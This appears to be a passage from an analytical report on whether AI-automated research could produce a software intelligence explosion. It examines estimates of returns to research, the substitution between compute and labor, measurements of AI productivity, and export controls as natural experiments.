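| Stockfish | 2.4 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |

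Stockfish has the best data of the software fields, with about 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Dividing the growth rates gives an r almost three times as high as the full fit does, because efficiency and inputs did not both grow steadily. For example, efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network. The full fit gives an r below 1, but not by enough to rule out a true value of 1 or more.

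The last four estimates each use a single average rate of progress. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the people who published papers in each field. They had no direct figure for efficiency growth in SAT solvers, so they took Fichte and colleagues' conclusion that software had contributed at least as much as hardware, and assumed that software doubled in efficiency every two years, as hardware did. With so little data, the results depend heavily on the priors, which favored steady exponential growth. That helps explain why the fitted values are close to the ones from simple division.

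### The problem with smooth growth

When inputs and efficiency both grow smoothly, the ratio of their growth rates is easy to calculate, but it equals r only if research input drives progress, which smooth data can't show. In this invented example, efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, and all three explanations fit the data perfectly.

| Explanation | λ | β | r | Immediate effect of doubling research inputs |
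|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research matters a lot, and ideas quickly get harder to find | 1 | 1 | 1 | Progress is 2 times as fast |
| Research matters a little, and ideas slowly get harder to find | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | Progress is 1.15 times as fast |
| Something else drives progress at a constant rate | 0 | 0 | Undefined | None |

Under the third explanation, automating research would achieve nothing. Erdil and colleagues could not reject this possibility even for the US economy. Productivity and research inputs had a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data were equivalent to only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The standard error of 0.06 in the table excludes the 6 of 100 resampled datasets in which more research appeared to slow progress. If those are included, the uncertainty about r is unbounded.

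For Stockfish, the number of tests varied enough over time to give significant evidence that testing matters. Even in this case, causation could partly run the other way if developers test more when they expect quick progress.

The choice of input also changes the estimate of r. A researcher studying chess programs could count only the people who work on the best ones or everybody who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, which makes r look smaller. All of these problems affect estimates for AI companies, because their staff, experiments and training runs have grown together for only a few years.

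### Can researchers replace experiments?

A single measure of research input hides an important question. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but the compute for experiments stays fixed, progress depends on how well one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. A common formula for combining the two is:

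research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute for experiments, L is labor and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose γ is one half, compute stays fixed and labor grows a thousandfold. If σ is 2, research effort rises 266-fold. If σ is 1, where the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), it rises 32-fold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labor would raise it to more than double.

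Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this changes the threshold. If σ is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is still r > 1. If σ is 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 in this example. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Efficiency growth could then explode with human researchers alone, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

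A regression on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 tests how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so the two appear to replace each other easily.

The second version of the regression measures compute by the number of nearly full-scale experiments it can support. Each of these experiments needs more compute as leading models grow. This version estimates σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that adding researchers contributes nothing without more large experiments.

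The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls by half relative to wages, and a company responds by using six times as much compute per researcher. Measured in compute, σ is ln 6 / ln 2, or 2.58. But if leading models have also become six times as large, a full-scale experiment now costs three times as much relative to wages, and the company runs the same number per researcher as before. Measured in full-scale experiments, σ is therefore zero.

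The right version depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate if the first version were correct. But the second version relies more heavily on their weakest data. They had no figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This holds the number of full-scale experiments constant, even though the second version requires measuring that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

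Companies could get better evidence by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that such experiments are now the best way to make progress on the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies AI labor instead of human labor. Companies could also ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both, which would be cheaper still.

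### Davidson's correction

The numerator in estimates of r is also a problem, because part of the measured gain from scale-dependent innovations comes from growth in training compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented figures to show how to remove that part.

A company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or 3.3. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company estimates how well its 2026 methods would perform with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If its 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that performance, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

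Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the bias in companies' own estimates is small, because they probably compare new methods with ones that are only a few months old. In the example, compute triples between the two models, which inflates the gain by a third. If the same improvement arrived evenly over the year and the company measured it every quarter, each comparison would involve less growth in compute and fewer new methods, so the total would be inflated by only about 7%. The bias is much larger in studies that compare today's methods with those of a decade ago.

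Even a small correction matters when r is close to the threshold. If research inputs tripled during the year in Davidson's example, r falls from 1.10 to 0.83. Davidson asks companies to publish both versions of the calculation.

### The case for compute bottlenecks

In an Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho puts much more weight on compute. Ho agrees that faster software progress raises estimates of r, but argues that a deeper flaw in existing models of an intelligence explosion is that none of them treats growth in training compute as a source of software progress. They may therefore greatly overestimate how much research effort contributes.

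Davidson's correction covers one year's new methods at one level of compute. An intelligence explosion would require efficiency to rise by several powers of ten while compute hardly grew. Researchers would have to keep finding methods that work well at that level of compute. Ho suspects that this is hard, since otherwise they would already have found them.

Experiments could be a second bottleneck. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Ho adds that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, so researchers needed large models to find out that the idea worked.

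Ho leans against an intelligence explosion but sees a roughly 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year. Better data might avoid the bottleneck, for instance if AI systems could build better tasks for reinforcement learning. Forethought notes that scale-dependent innovations can support either side of the argument, depending on the rest of the model.

Tadepalli finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, more than every other factor combined. But Tadepalli's model leaves out bottlenecks in both training compute and experiment compute, so 49% is too high if Ho is right about either one.

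### Measuring AI's contribution

AI systems do not yet do all the research, so forecasters also need to know how much these systems contribute now. The easiest way to estimate this is to ask the people who use them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported productivity gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and Anthropic's staff reported about fourfold gains with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

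METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The survey had a small sample, coarse questions and a problematic framing, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. One of those earlier studies found that AI tools made software developers less productive in early 2025.

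Code volume is easier to count but no better as a measure of research. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More lines do not necessarily mean more useful code, and coding is only part of the job. If coding takes 30% of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher finishes a project only 1.36 times as fast.

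Direct comparisons between AI and people avoid some of these problems. Anthropic tested whether its models or its researchers made better decisions about what to do next in a research project. Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Models also generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues find these results hard to put on a common scale.

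Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself depends on how much each further improvement in AI adds to research, which even an accurate figure for the total speed-up would not show. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement must add. They assume that better methods work like extra compute, and in Epoch AI's data, ECI rises by about 6.5 points when ln(compute) rises by 1. If r is 1, a 6.5-point rise in ECI must also raise the logarithm of research effort by 1, which is about 15% more research effort for each ECI point.

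The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, the gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. This is an average over more than a year, so the gain per point could be higher for the latest models.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. With tenfold software progress, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would be 12%, still above the 9% estimate. This assumes that each unit adds only about 4 points to the index, so that tenfold software progress and fourfold compute growth together add a realistic 15 points a year. At 6.5 points per unit, the threshold would fall to 7%, below the estimate, but the two would together add 24 points a year, far more than the index has actually risen.

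Spending provides a check that does not rely on self-reports. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the effect of 1% more AI labor on research effort equals AI labor's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues infer from a 2023 study that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more AI workers. If AI labor made up 10% of research spending, each point would add only 1.5–3% to research effort. For each point to add 15%, AI labor would have to make up at least half of research spending.

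No company publishes this share, but it is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth also makes r harder to estimate, because counts of staff and chips understate how fast research inputs grow.

### What Davidson infers from the recent speed-up

The acceleration at Anthropic provides a more direct but less precise test of the loop. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson divides the loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labor, more labor produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

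Davidson now considers the first stage much stronger, because a moderate rise in ECI seems to have brought a large increase in research labor. For the second stage, Davidson argues that progress has roughly doubled in speed even though compute growth has not accelerated. If compute were already a tight bottleneck, the extra labor should have made little difference. This is evidence against a σ near zero, but a bottleneck could still appear as labor grows further. Davidson revises the third stage only slightly, because part of the speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

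The conclusions about the first two stages depend on AI having caused most of the speed-up. METR judges that it did, but could not publish most of its key evidence. If reinforcement learning or a larger model family caused the speed-up instead, then the speed-up shows little about whether labor can replace experiments. Davidson accepts part of this point, noting that anyone who doubts AI's role should raise their estimate of the third stage.

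Davidson is moderately more confident in an intelligence explosion than before but still unsure whether one will happen. Even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

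## Using changes in compute growth as a test

Davidson's inference about bottlenecks relies on a period when AI progress sped up but compute growth did not. A slowdown in compute growth would test more of the rival explanations, because their predictions agree only while compute stays on its trend.

### The growth of time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's time horizon, Y, depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain A. Writing Y = F(A × C) and differentiating the logarithm gives:

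growth in Y = ε × (growth in C + growth in A)

All growth rates here are yearly and on a logarithmic scale. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

To estimate ε, they compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where compute varies but methods hardly do. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. The gains leveled off among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so larger models had less text per parameter. They corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the least compute that could reach the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The resulting ε is about 0.454, so ten times more compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8. A single slope explained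 95% of the variation within the families.

The growth in Y came from METR's measurements, and the growth in C from Epoch AI's compute estimates for the non-Chinese models among them. Software progress is what remains:

growth in A = (growth in Y) / ε − growth in C

The estimate is 1.265 (95% interval 0.667 to 3.614), which means efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year (95% interval 2 to 37). Unlike Ho and colleagues' estimate, this one includes post-training.

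The estimate also depends heavily on the period. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the same ε and fourfold compute growth, the 131-day figure implies software progress of about 17-fold a year and the 89-day figure about 130-fold. The 89-day figure more likely reflects a rise in ε from reasoning training. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 could not show this rise, because they are not reasoning models.

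### When compute growth halves

The equation leaves open whether software progress itself needs growing compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it does. They use the idea production function from the previous section, with compute for experiments as the only research input. After a period of adjustment, software then grows r times as fast as experiment compute. If experiment and training compute grow together, the equation becomes:

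growth in Y = ε × (1 + r) × growth in compute

Halving compute growth therefore halves the growth of time horizons. The comparison within model families supports a constant ε, but it can't test the assumption about software, because the methods in each family stay the same.

Suppose that compute grows by 1.41 a year in natural log units and software by 1.27, or roughly fourfold and 3.6-fold. With an ε of 0.454, time horizons double about every seven months. Now suppose that compute growth halves to 0.705. If software progress is independent of compute, growth in time horizons slows to (0.705 + 1.27) / (1.41 + 1.27), or 74%, of its previous rate. If software progress moves in proportion to compute growth, growth in time horizons slows to 50% of its previous rate.

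| Software progress | Pace left if compute growth halves | New doubling time | Pace left if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of compute | 74% | 9 months | 47% |
| Depends on compute and human staff | 55% | 12 months | 10% |
| Proportional to compute | 50% | 14 months | 0% |

The middle row extends a rough calculation by Whitfill and colleagues, in which the number of staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year after compute growth slows. It leaves out AI labor, so the true figure could be much higher.

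The forecasts are based on a reconstruction of OpenAI's compute from 2018 to 2025, extended with the company's own spending projections. In those projections, compute growth stays near its trend until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown moves the forecast arrival of models that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown begins. In a variant where ε shrinks as compute grows, which fits the model families slightly better, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

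### What the forecasts got wrong so far

Nobody can check the slowdown forecast yet because compute growth has not slowed. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and seems likely to stay on trend through 2030. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

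The slowdown forecast and its baseline are both based on a seven-month doubling time, which was too long. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025. With a doubling every seven months, the leading model of February 2026 should have reached about 6.5 hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. That one result proves little, since the interval around the estimate began at 5.3 hours, but METR's shorter doubling times are based on more models. Cotra, who works at METR, made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January and within two months found the ones about software engineering much too conservative. Later models are harder to score because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable and because METR has not published results on its older task set for some of them, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

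This error counts against strict proportionality. Time horizons have grown about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019, but compute growth did not double, so either ε or the relation between software and compute must have changed. One or both could also change during a slowdown, in either direction.

### Natural experiments and instruments

Researchers need not wait for the whole industry to slow down. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one input for some developers and leaves others alone. Economists call a variable that captures such an event an instrument. It has to meet two conditions: it must change compute substantially, and it must have no other route to capability. Whitfill suggests such an instrument as a remedy for selection bias. The simplest estimate is then:

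effect of compute = (difference in capability) / (difference in log₁₀(compute))

Suppose a chip ban leaves some developers with a tenth of their rivals' compute, and this difference alone lowers their models' scores by 10 index points. If scarcity also pushes them to find methods that raise their scores by 3 points, the gap is 7 and compute looks less important than it is. If instead the same government also cuts off their access to teacher models, which lowers their scores by another 3 points, the gap is 13 and compute looks more important than it is.

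The second condition is stricter for some questions than for others. Estimating ε requires methods to stay the same, but deciding between the rows of the table above only requires that any change in methods result from the change in compute. In the latter case, methods that developers find because chips are scarce count as part of the effect of compute, while a simultaneous crackdown on distillation would still bias the result.

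Whitfill and Wu used an instrumental variable in their study of whether compute can replace researchers. Rising productivity could increase both wages and compute per employee, which would distort a simple regression, so they predicted each company's ratio of wages to compute costs from local wages for skilled workers. Local wages clearly influence what a company pays. But the method also requires that local wages affect compute per employee only through relative costs. This is doubtful because DeepSeek, the only one of the four companies in China, has both low local wages and limited access to chips.

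### Export controls

US export controls are the most obvious candidate for this test, because American officials, rather than Chinese developers, chose their timing. But in their first year, the controls hardly reduced the raw computing power of the chips Nvidia could sell in China. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China, as nearly identical to the restricted chips except for bandwidth. The US banned those chips too in late 2023.

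Even if export controls had a large effect on compute, comparing Chinese and American developers would not isolate that effect. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese companies' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as to the controls. Companies that follow the leaders may also need fewer experiments. Epoch AI looked for evidence of this in the accounts of two Chinese developers and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

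Distillation is a larger problem. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If the lag stays limited despite the controls, compute may matter little, or distillation may have made up for the missing compute.

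The sharpest event so far is a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, and restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic were also tightening their safeguards against distillation. One person familiar with the matter said that those safeguards had already helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, and that the new rule could push its release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model whose design, it says, lets it match models three to four times its size. Because compute, distillation and methods all changed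 within a few months, their effects are hard to separate.

A better comparison would be among Chinese companies. All of them face the safeguards, but some rent far more computing power overseas than others. If the heavy renters start to fall behind the rest only after November 2026, lost compute is the likely cause. This test requires data on where each company trains its models, and few companies publish it.

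Loosening export controls would also be informative, since it would not push developers to economize on compute. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* projects that selling Nvidia's H200 chips up to the permitted limit would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its 2026 baseline. But the strongest developers would probably get most of the chips, which would reintroduce selection bias.

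Two studies from 2026 use the dates of the controls, but neither measures the effect of compute on capability. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* measures how often programmers copied projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around four policy dates. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, presented at a conference in April, finds that benchmark performance rose after successive restrictions. Scores were rising everywhere in those years, so the increase shows an effect of the restrictions only if it was faster or slower than it would have been without them.

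### DeepSeek

People often cite DeepSeek as proof that better methods can replace chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million H100 chip-hours to train Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse. Sanderson and colleagues take this 11-fold difference as a sign that capabilities could keep improving if compute stopped growing, but they note that the chips and several methods differed.

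The case is suggestive because DeepSeek came close to the frontier with few chips. But nobody knows what it would have built with more, and its chief executive has said that the company's problem is the chip bans, not money. The H800 also had slower connections rather than much less computing power, so the bans had not yet created the shortage that a clean test requires. Epoch AI sees DeepSeek's innovations as part of the usual pattern, in which models become about three times cheaper to develop each year. If so, the innovations might have appeared without the chip limits. DeepSeek also became famous because it succeeded, and a fair test would include every developer that faced the same limits.

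### Chip shortages and data center delays

Chip shortages are attractive instruments because they have little to do with any one developer's methods. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. But shortages affect nearly everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. The leading developers can also avoid them by outbidding others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

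Delays from a late grid connection or a storm at a building site are closer to random, and they affect one company at a time. But they usually last only months, and the company can meanwhile rent chips elsewhere or take them from other work. Delays caused by poor management can't be used for this test, because badly run companies may also do worse research. OpenAI's flat pretraining loss before 2026 can't be used either because, according to gw, the company's chip supply kept growing and the problem was its methods.

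### How long a test would take

In the illustration, halving compute growth makes the predictions from the two extreme assumptions diverge by only a third per year. The real divergence would start more slowly, because software progress would take time to adjust. The next table shows how many times longer the time horizon would be if software progress were independent of compute than if it were proportional. The last column uses the idea production function with λ = 1.

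| Years since compute growth halved | Software slows at once | Software slows gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, about a factor of two in either direction. The ratio between two such models, one from before the slowdown and one from after, is uncertain by a factor of about 2.8. With gradual adjustment, the gap takes four and a half years to grow that large. Averaging four models at each end would cut the wait to a little over two and a half years, if their errors are independent. Even if compute growth stopped completely, it would take about three years to get a clear answer from a single pair of models.

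Comparing countries would be no faster as a test. If Chinese compute growth halved while American progress kept its pace, Chinese models would fall about three months further behind each year under one assumption and six under the other. The lag on Epoch AI's index has varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023, so it would take more than three years for the two predictions to differ by more than that 10-month range.

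A useful test therefore needs roughly three to five years of divergence. If compute growth slows around 2028, as OpenAI's projections implied, the results would be available in the early 2030s. Developers could get a partial answer sooner from their own pretraining losses, which are much less noisy than time horizons but don't capture post-training.
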